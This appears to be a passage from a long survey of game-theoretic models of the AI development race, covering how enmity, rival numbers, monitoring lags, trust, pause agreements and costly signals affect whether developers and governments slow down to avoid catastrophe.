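In the earlier example, enmity is 0.5, A leads by 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If *d* is 0.4, pledging 71% of the prize lowers enmity to 0.2, which is just enough to make A completely safe. A's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, since it now receives a smaller prize for certain instead of a larger one that it would probably destroy. B's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.57.

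Developers gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues model it as taking effect only if every competitor signs, so no developer can stay out and benefit from the others' promises. They find that developers that join before learning their capabilities would rarely want to leave afterwards, and conclude that the clause is credible.

A still has a reason to break the pledge once it has won safely, because it gets 1 by keeping the whole prize and only 0.71 by honouring the pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If B expects A not to pay, the clause doesn't reduce B's enmity, and the race is as dangerous as it would be without the clause. The clause therefore works only with an enforcer that the winner can't overpower.

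### The prize and the shared danger

In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers train and release a series of models, so those that eventually lose can also do harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's and the loser's precautions matter equally, developers with an enmity of 1 and no information choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's mattered, unless that amount would have been close to complete safety. Each developer still loses speed by taking precautions, but its precautions now prevent only part of the danger.

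*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much this sharing of the danger speeds up a race and how much the prize for winning does. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

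The danger is a hazard, meaning the chance per month that a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer with dangerous systems. In Gan's baseline the first effect is stronger, so delay reduces the total danger:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
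|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen to maximise joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Takeoff can still finish with so little research because computing power doubles every six months. The joint payoff includes only the developers' own stakes, so the common rule is the one that suits the industry best, and the public might prefer a different rule.

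The gap between the first and last rows comes from how much a developer demands in return for a month's delay. Under the common rule, the month needs to reduce the total hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving the payoff a month later. A racing developer requires a reduction of

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half), and *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. The first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. It comes to 0.75 points. The second term is the contest for the prize, and with *κ* at 0.075 it comes to 7.5 points. A racing developer therefore rejects any delay that would cut the hazard by less than about 8.3 points a month.

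The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each developer first has to count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the common rule's reduction. The shares differ because the two forces multiply each other. They average 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

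Gan assumed that racing developers would devote half their computing power to research, then chose the value of *κ* that made them do so, so these percentages are not evidence about how much competition drives real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The calibration supports the claim that, if delay would reduce the danger as much as Gan assumes, impatience and shared hazard alone can't explain why developers would race that fast. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* fits the assumed behaviour.

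The model also suggests that devoting computing power to safety is a poor substitute for slowing down. If every developer must devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the racers put the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

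### The number of rivals

Adding developers makes the race more dangerous in most of these models, though for different reasons. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

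When there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that two firms each value a safe win at 100 and a disaster at −200, and that any AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Building AGI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20, so a firm with no rival wouldn't do it. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −80, because a disaster would hurt the firm even if the rival caused it. Joining the race and winning half the time is worth −50, so the firm joins. With these numbers the two firms are in an assurance game, since each would stay out if it could count on the other to do the same.

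This model also implies that restricting computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed.

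Gan also finds that more rivals mean more racing. With two developers, research takes 11% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. But these results assume that a new developer leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged at any given research share, so each developer takes a smaller fraction of that hazard into account. If each developer instead brings its own fixed hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three developers, and research can fall when a fourth joins. Total danger still rises with each added developer in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five, because the number of dangerous projects grows.

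The two papers also model different changes to the industry. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more firms share a fixed total of resources, while in Gan's, each new developer brings its own computing power. The first model is a better guide to a merger that pools the partners' chips, and the second to the entry of a developer with its own chips.

Armstrong's model contains a clearer exception. In the last two rows of the first table, going from two developers to five raises the danger from 10% to 22% when capabilities are public, but lowers it from 3% to 1% when each developer knows only its own. In the second case, only weak developers take risks, and the strongest of five is rarely weak. This has little practical value, because a regulator would have to add developers while preventing them from learning each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues favour encouraging developers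 to merge. Their model doesn't count what customers would lose from reduced competition, and neither does Gan's.

Competition can also make developers too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a product immediately or test it first. The advantage of being early can cause a race to the bottom, but each firm may also wait to see whether its rival's product turns out to be safe. In some cases both firms would earn more if both released early, yet only one does, or neither. Waiting is useful because a dangerous product's flaws become apparent after release, and the firm that released it can then withdraw it. This may describe faulty chatbots well, but not a catastrophe that destroys the whole industry, because no rival would be left to learn from it.

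The models differ on whether one developer can start a slowdown alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of the three developers drops to the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it bound everyone.

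In Gan's model with *N* developers, a small act of restraint by one makes its rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a developer would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is less. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With four, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than eight times what a developer would be worth without it.

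### Open publication

Publishing research findings is different from revealing how capable a developer is, because rivals can use the findings to catch up. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. They then share a single frontier, which removes the contest because nobody can get ahead. Sharing also brings the benefit a developer gets from speeding up back into proportion with the hazard it counts. With separate frontiers, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the added hazard. With a shared frontier, its research also has only a third as much effect on the arrival date, so developers choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

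Partial openness could have the opposite effect. In Armstrong's model the winner's safety is *Δ*/*e*, so a leader that publishes enough to halve its lead, while keeping the ability to pull ahead again, also halves its safety. Gan notes that real releases are delayed, that developers keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish. Each developer would benefit from using the others' findings while withholding its own. Open publication therefore requires someone to enforce a promise that developers have reason to break.

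A leader might instead share discoveries only with a laggard that agrees to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* models such a pact between great powers, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other technical knowledge. The pact can sometimes hold without a court to enforce it. Two companies could make the same exchange by contract, but a competition authority might see it as one company rewarding another for not competing.

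### Choosing only once

In the one-shot models, developers cannot watch a rival and respond. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might reach the dangerous equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions in reply to the others, but they calculate only the equilibrium itself. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts months or years, but each developer chooses a single research share for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh remove this restriction by letting firms change speed at every date.

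Like the payoff tables, one-shot models leave out retaliation and promises to slow down only while rivals do, so they may make cooperation look harder than it is. If all three developers in Gan's model agreed to the common rule, any one of them could speed up and keep its whole head start until the end of takeoff. With *κ* at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5, while a one-month head start raises them by only 8%. A developer whose rivals noticed and caught up within a month would therefore gain far less by cheating than the model assumes.

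## Models of when developers stop or slow down

A developer that can watch its rivals can also respond to them, so each has to consider what the others will do if it stops. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in two papers about firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, from August 2026, a firm that stops cannot start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, a firm can slow down and speed up again. The other three models in this section, by Tan, by Stafford and colleagues, and by Gan, are about governments.

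### When a firm stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't restart. It keeps earning from the technology it has already built, but its profit falls if its rival continues. A disaster that ends both firms' profits forever can happen only while at least one firm is still developing, and the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology.

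Suppose B has already stopped and A is deciding whether to continue for another month. Continuing would raise A's profit in every later month but risk losing all of that profit. If another month adds 3% to profit, A continues when the chance of disaster is 2% and stops when it is 4%. In general, once its rival has stopped, a firm continues until the percentage gain in profit from another month of development falls to the chance of disaster in that month. The firm's patience does not affect this decision, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

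Competition for customers raises the gain from continuing development, so firms stop later. In one of the paper's examples, development increases what a firm could earn at a rate of 0.3, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so the figures here assume years. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop after 1.0 years, when the hazard has risen to 0.3. If a firm can also win customers from a rival it is level with, the gain rises by 0.5 and both firms may continue for 3.5 years, until the hazard reaches 0.8. Continuing that long raises the chance of a disaster before they stop from 22% to 78%.

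### Why visible stops limit the race

With perfect monitoring, neither firm in this example develops for longer than 3.5 years. If both reach that point and A stops, B sees this at once. Since A's technology will never improve again, further development is no longer worth the danger for B, so B stops too. A can therefore end the danger by stopping, without falling behind. Continuing wouldn't be worth the danger for A even in the best case, where B's technology stays where it is. The argument extends to any number of firms, since each can expect the rest to stop if it does.

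The more advanced firm always goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started, which is 1.9 years in the example. Either both firms stop together at the upper limit, or one stops early and the other continues for a while but stops before reaching that limit.

The firms can reach this result without a contract or regulator, but only if stops are irreversible. B can follow A safely because A can't restart once B has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh justify this assumption by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. It might hold for a company that closed its research division, but would not for one that suspended a training run.

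The upper limit also depends on the danger ending when development ends. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard stay at its last level after both firms stop, as it might if the systems already in use were themselves dangerous. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard, and the limit comes where the proportional gain in profit falls to

*λ*′/(*r* + *λ*),

where *λ* is the hazard, *λ*′ is how fast it is rising and *r* is the discount rate. In the example, this expression never exceeds 0.4, while the gain for two level firms stays at 0.8. There is no longer any upper limit on how far they might go.

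### Monitoring lags and the war of attrition

The monitoring lag is the time it takes a developer's rivals to learn that it has changed course. During this lag, a developer that has stopped loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the disaster the rival might cause.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a more dangerous race. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is constant at 1. Taking a year as the unit again, the chance of disaster within a year of racing is 63%. Each firm would stop immediately if it knew that the other was stopping too. As multiples of a firm's current annual profit, the outcomes are worth:

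| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never notices | 0.74 |

If the rival will stop when it notices, stopping first is better than racing as long as news arrives at a rate above

*rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*),

where *α* is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit and *β* the effect of its rival's. With these numbers the rate is 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 years. At that lag the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster strikes, but joint safety is worth so much more than racing that the gamble breaks even.

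If news travels more slowly than that, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Stopping together is also an equilibrium. If news travels faster, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, but the firms may still delay because each would rather stop second. With an average lag of one month, the first firm to stop gets a payoff of 9.06, while the second gets 9.60 because it gains ground until it learns that its rival has stopped. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which both firms lose by waiting and each hopes the other will stop first.

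Faster monitoring shortens this contest. The advantage of stopping second is limited to what a firm can gain during the lag, while every month of joint racing does both firms serious harm. Once monitoring is fast enough, the expected time that the firms race past the limit is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

### Trust in the rival

All of this assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A rational developer could behave the same way if it were convinced that the danger was imaginary.

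Call a rival willing if it would stop when it learned that the other firm had. The firms might stop together at a moment they both expect, or one might stop first and hope that the other follows. With an average lag of two years, the payoffs are:

| What a willing rival is doing | The firm's choice | Payoff if the rival is willing | Payoff if the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping now | Stop now | 10 | 0.74 |
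| Stopping now | Wait for confirmation | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Waiting for the other to stop | Stop now | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Waiting for the other to stop | Keep racing | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Stopping together is worthwhile if the firm thinks its rival is at least 9% likely to be willing. Stopping first takes more trust, at least 17%. These figures create three regions:

- Below 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
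- Between 9% and 17%, immediate joint stopping and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. If each firm's trust is 50%, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most 4%.

Faster detection moves these thresholds in opposite directions. Cutting the average lag from two years to one raises the payoff of stopping first from 3.24 to 4.68, because a willing rival follows sooner. It also raises the payoff of waiting for confirmation from 5.45 to 6.88. A firm then has less reason to take its rival's stop on trust, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

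Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which trust is about 8%. If the average lag is longer than 2.3 years, the firms can stop together. If it is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A large improvement in monitoring would therefore help, but a modest one could do harm.

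The thresholds are low because racing is extremely dangerous in this example. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the paper's formulas would give a threshold of 38% trust with a two-year lag. Monitoring cannot entirely replace trust, because at the original hazard a firm needs about 5% trust before it stops first, even with instant detection.

### Slowing down and speeding up again

Developers have mostly discussed slowing down rather than stopping permanently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed of capabilities progress from 0 to 1 at every moment. Safety also advances, at a fixed speed *g* that the firms don't control. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed the level that safety research can handle, and it can grow with the gap. A firm that has gone too far can pause, but the danger continues until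 safety catches up.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the safe level. They can pace, which means advancing together at speed *g* with no danger, or race together at speed 1. If both advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at a rate *n*, the gain from its own progress less the loss from its rival's. With *r* as the discount rate, the payoffs per unit of current profit are

pacing: 1/(*r* − *gn*)

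racing: 1/(*r* − *n* + *λ*).

Here *λ* is the effective hazard, the constant hazard under which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. Pacing pays more than racing if *λ* > (1 − *g*)*n*, where (1 − *g*)*n* is the extra profit growth from racing.

Let *n* be 0.2, *g* be 0.5 and *r* be 0.25. Pacing is then worth 1/0.15, or 6.67. Racing is worth 10 if the effective hazard is 0.05 and 4 if it is 0.20. Pacing and racing are worth the same when the hazard is 0.10.

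This calculation shows which outcome both firms would prefer, but not which outcomes are equilibria. The equilibria depend on each firm's best response to its rival, which gives two cutoffs. The lower one is also (1 − *g*)*n*, or 0.10. A firm at the safe level does at least as well racing alone as it does when both race, so if both firms do better racing together than pacing together, pacing together is not an equilibrium.

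The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, so it can't be calculated from *n* alone. If *α* is 0.5 and the rival's progress lowers profit at a rate of 0.3, *n* is 0.2 and the upper cutoff is 0.25. The upper cutoff is higher than the lower cutoff because slowing alone costs a firm more than slowing together. When both firms slow, the rival's slower progress offsets part of the profit each firm gives up.

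Between 0.10 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that will keep racing whatever happens. This is the assurance game again, except that the firms can change speed at any time. Above 0.25, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader at the safe level would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival never slowed. The leader may still prefer to race if capabilities are already so far ahead of safety that waiting would take too long.

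In the paper's pacing equilibrium, the leader has to let the follower develop at full speed until the two are level, and then they pace together. In one example, the effective hazard lies between the cutoffs and the leader starts at the safe level with a small lead. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. If it slows until the rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, and the same formulas give it 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to join in. The possible loss is small because the leader can resume racing if the rival doesn't.

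A conditional promise can also support pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh prove that this arrangement is an equilibrium exactly when pacing yields a higher payoff than racing. The threat is credible because, at these hazard levels, racing is the best response to a rival that races.

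Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher, or developers are more patient. But safety research alone can't rule out a race. When the hazard rises in proportion to how far capabilities exceed the safe level, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of danger even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

### Hidden internal capabilities

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. They assume that rivals see only deployed models, and that only deployed models earn money or create danger.

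A firm that secretly races until its rival discovers the breach gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the length of that delay. The rival can then race too, but both move at the same speed, so it never closes the gap. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more attractive, and between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is no longer than some maximum.

This example uses the earlier numbers and assumes that the hazard jumps to a constant level whenever capabilities exceed the safe level. If the hazard jumps to 0.15, a developer gains from cheating only when the delay exceeds about 2.4 years. If it jumps to 0.11, barely above the lower cutoff, pacing collapses when the delay exceeds about five months. Pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and holds with any delay if it is above the upper cutoff.

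This seems to conflict with *Racing to Ruin*, where faster detection could do harm, but the firms in the two models are detecting different things. In *Racing to Ruin*, they are already racing and each is waiting for the other to stop, so detecting a stop quickly can reward waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they are already pacing, and detecting a sprint quickly leaves the cheater with a smaller lead. Monitoring is therefore more reliably useful for sustaining an agreement than for starting one. Openness has another danger in Armstrong's one-shot model, where it may reveal that the race is close.

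Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work inside the company. The evaluator would have to look at research as well as finished AI systems, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, outsiders who see that a deployed system looks safe learn nothing about what the company has built since.

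They assume that hidden systems are harmless until deployment, which is generous. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and the model might cause harm inside the company. Early disclosure would then be more valuable than they calculate, because it could also reveal an existing danger.

### Racing at an expected loss

A less hopeful model dates from December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two "sovereign agents", in effect governments, competing to deploy artificial general intelligence first. Suppose that a safe deployment is worth 100 to whoever goes first and nothing to the other, that deployment costs 10, and that it has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 200. A side that deploys first can expect

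0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30.

A side that lets its rival deploy first can expect a payoff of −80, because it suffers the same disaster with no chance of the prize. Each side therefore tries to go first, even though it expects a loss.

A worse disaster doesn't weaken the incentive to deploy first. If each side would lose 400 in a disaster, deploying first is worth −110 and coming second is worth −160, so the advantage of going first is still 50. The loss from disaster cancels out because each side suffers it no matter who deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which the sides race at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 17 to 150 when each side would lose 200 in a disaster, and extends to 283 when each would lose 400.

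Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a nuclear strike can preserve the peace, so it has more reason to hold back when war would be more destructive, whereas a developer that holds back only lets its rival deploy.

That last assumption matters because if both sides could hold back and get 0, each would prefer that to −30, and they would be in an assurance game. Tan discusses an earlier model of this kind by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the sides choose before a race begins and a high enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that once a race is under way, each side should assume that the other will continue. *Racing to Ruin* also begins with a race under way, but in its model a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too. A negative expected value therefore makes a race unavoidable only if the sides also believe that holding back won't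 lead others to do the same.

Worry about safety can give a side more reason to go first. If it thinks its own deployment has a 60% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 50% chance, going first is worth an extra 20 when the disaster cost is 200, and an extra 40 when it is 400. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Altman. This part of the model may apply more directly to companies than the rest does, since company leaders have used such reasoning to justify competing at all.

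Other parts of the model fit companies less well. A company that comes second can often keep some customers, and in the first example each side would rather come second if the runner-up received more than 42% of the prize. Companies are also easier to hold liable than great powers. Tan shows that a private penalty on the side that deploys would prevent the cancellation, because its rival wouldn't share the penalty. But the penalty needed to align the interests of both sides is twice each side's loss from the disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money if the disaster were the ruin of the world, and considers the method most useful for disasters that people would survive.

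Tan also expects monitoring to have different effects at different stages. Proof that a rival is years from deployment would let the leader concentrate on safety. Near the end, proof that the leader is almost ready might prompt the laggard to deploy an unsafe system before it loses.

### Desperate laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) looks more closely at when laggards take such risks. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

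A moderately hostile laggard, or one too weak to have much chance of winning, holds back unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard deploys early, since cutting corners is its only way to win, so the danger falls if it catches up. This complicates the finding from Armstrong's one-shot model that a larger lead makes a race safer, because a lead can either discourage a rival or leave it with nothing to lose by taking risks.

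Making the technology safer can also raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low enmity, if the most powerful version that a state can build has a risk of disaster above about 20% per attempt, both states wait while one is ahead, and they use only a weaker version if they draw level. If safety research cuts the risk to just under 17%, they always deploy the most powerful version available. That version is still riskier than the weaker one, which has a 5% risk per attempt, so the overall chance of disaster rises. Once the technology is safe enough that states always use the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the overall danger.

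Stafford and colleagues note that rival technology firms face similar pressures. But they assume that both sides consider a shared disaster worse than losing. A purely profit-seeking company in a winner-take-all market would not, so it would have even more reason to gamble than the most hostile state in their model.

### Threats to resume racing

Many proposals for a slowdown rely on each side's threat to resume racing if the other cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines when this threat works between two governments. Both pause development, but each can secretly resume it. If monitoring catches a cheater in time, the other side can restart and turn the breach into an open race. In the main example, a government's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances.

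Let *q* be the chance of catching a cheater in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5,

which means *q* must be at least 32%. So monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses most attempts. But this works only if the side that discovers a breach would actually restart. It would here, because it gets 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting.

That comparison changes when racing is more dangerous. A government that restarts regains a half share of strategic control, which is worth 2 if both sides survive. In the main example, an open race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, so the expected value of this share is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This exceeds the 0.8 that the government loses by restarting, made up of 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 from the added risk to everything else it values. If the chance of catastrophe is 80%, the share is worth only 0.4, which is less than the development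 costs alone. The government would then rather let the cheater go ahead, so no amount of monitoring can deter a rival that understands this.

Safety research during the pause can make the threat to restart the race credible again by making a race less dangerous. Gan calculates that if racing from the start carries an 80% risk, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. The agreement therefore needs some other safeguard for the first six months.

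The agreement expires because chips keep accumulating during the pause. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. To have the same chance of detecting the cheating before the follower catches up, monitors have to work faster, which costs more. In the main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8.

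These dates depend on payoffs Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start and overtakes the leader still loses the race to build the most advanced AI if the leader restarts on schedule.

Companies may have less time than governments to reach an agreement, because leading developers can be closer together. If the follower starts six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and at the baseline cost of monitoring no agreement is possible even at the start. A cap on chip purchases during a slowdown would address the cause directly. For companies, a regulator's fine or shutdown order could also replace retaliation. That threat would remain credible however dangerous a race had become, because carrying it out would not require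 restarting the race.

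## Models of costly signals between developers

Whether a developer should slow down often depends on how much it trusts its rival, and cheap talk does little to build that trust. Costly signals can do more, but only under certain conditions, which an economist worked out for job applicants and political scientists later adapted to states.

### Separating the cautious from the reckless

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. In its example, some applicants produce 1 and the others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, in money and effort.

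Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education costs a more productive applicant 0.75, leaving 1.25, which is better than 1. It costs a less productive applicant 1.5, leaving only 0.5, so that applicant doesn't study. The employers' belief that educated applicants are more productive is therefore correct, and they have no reason to change it. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

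The same reasoning applies to a cautious developer, which would keep to a slowdown as long as its rival did, and a reckless one, which would race anyway. Either type gains 30 if its rival believes it is cautious, because the rival then eases off. Delaying a finished model by two months reduces a cautious developer's payoff by 20 and a reckless one's by 40, perhaps because the reckless one cares more about being first. If a delay convinces the rival, the cautious developer gains 10 overall, while the reckless one would lose 10. Only the cautious developer delays, so its rival can take the delay as proof of caution.

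Now suppose a reckless developer gains 50 from being believed, because it can race ahead while its rival holds back. Its net gain from delaying is 10, so both types delay, and delaying does not reveal which type a developer is.

A longer delay might still work. If the cost rises in proportion to the length, each month costs the cautious developer 10 and the reckless one 20. The reckless developer would delay for at most 2.5 months to gain 50, and the cautious one for up to 3 months to gain 30. Any delay between those lengths separates them. But if the reckless developer's gain is above 60, a delay long enough to deter it is too long for the cautious one. In general, a delay can separate the two types only if the ratio of the reckless developer's cost to the cautious one's exceeds the ratio of their gains from being believed. This condition is hard for AI developers to meet, because a reckless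 developer's eagerness to win raises both its cost of delay and its gain from a rival's restraint.

Signalling can also be wasteful. If Spence's two groups of applicants are the same size and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. With the education requirement, the more productive applicants end up with 1.25 and the others with 1, so everyone is worse off. Developers' delays may be less wasteful, since they could give safety research time to catch up.

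Spence assumes that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The leading AI developers are few and deal with each other repeatedly, so a developer that misled its rivals could expect them to doubt it next time. Reputation might therefore partly replace costly signals, though not if the developer expected its next model to settle the race.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

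After 1945, the United States had to convince other countries that it would go to war to defend distant interests. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the proposed solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state could make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares tying hands with sinking costs. A leader ties hands by making a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning, and sinks costs by spending money immediately, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that the lack of bluffing is a puzzle, because the reasoning behind it doesn't seem to work in every real crisis.

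The two-month delay is a sunk cost signal because the developer cannot recover the lost revenue, whatever it does next. The developer could instead tie its hands by signing a contract to pay 60 if it broke its promise to slow down. A cautious developer would keep the promise and pay nothing, whereas the delay cost it 20. A reckless developer that hoped to gain 50 by cheating would lose 10 overall.

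However, the contract could hold a cautious developer to a slowdown while its rival raced ahead. A conditional pledge, which binds the developer only while its rivals also hold back, removes that danger, but someone has to decide whether a rival has broken the deal.

The leaders in Fearon's model want to show that they are willing to fight. A developer that wants a slowdown has to show the opposite, and Yoder argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that this is harder. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, American observers couldn't easily tell whether China's cooperation reflected its aims or only its weakness. A lagging developer that calls for a slowdown has the same problem, because it would benefit from time to catch up even if it intended to race afterwards.

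Even an honest developer may lose ground to companies outside the deal if it slows down to reassure its rivals, whereas one that buys more chips to show that it is ready to race keeps the chips. Yoder adds that observers may not know why a developer cooperates. A developer might hold back a model because the model is dangerous or because it isn't ready to sell.

A developer that sends no signal may still have good intentions. In the late nineteenth century, Britain found it hard to judge whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade, because even a country that did could have left Britain to bear the cost of keeping markets open. Similarly, a small developer might care about safety but leave most safety research to larger companies.

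### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two methods differ in two ways at once: when the sender pays, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of signal, shown here with possible equivalents for a developer:

| | Cost is the same whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
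|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: delaying a finished model | Reducible cost: a deposit that the developer gets back if it keeps to a slowdown |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: a binding contract to fund outside inspectors for five years | Tying hands: a fine for breaking a pledge |

One action can combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is building bomb shelters, which is expensive in peacetime but makes any later war less costly. An installment cost can create its own commitment problem if the sender can stop paying.

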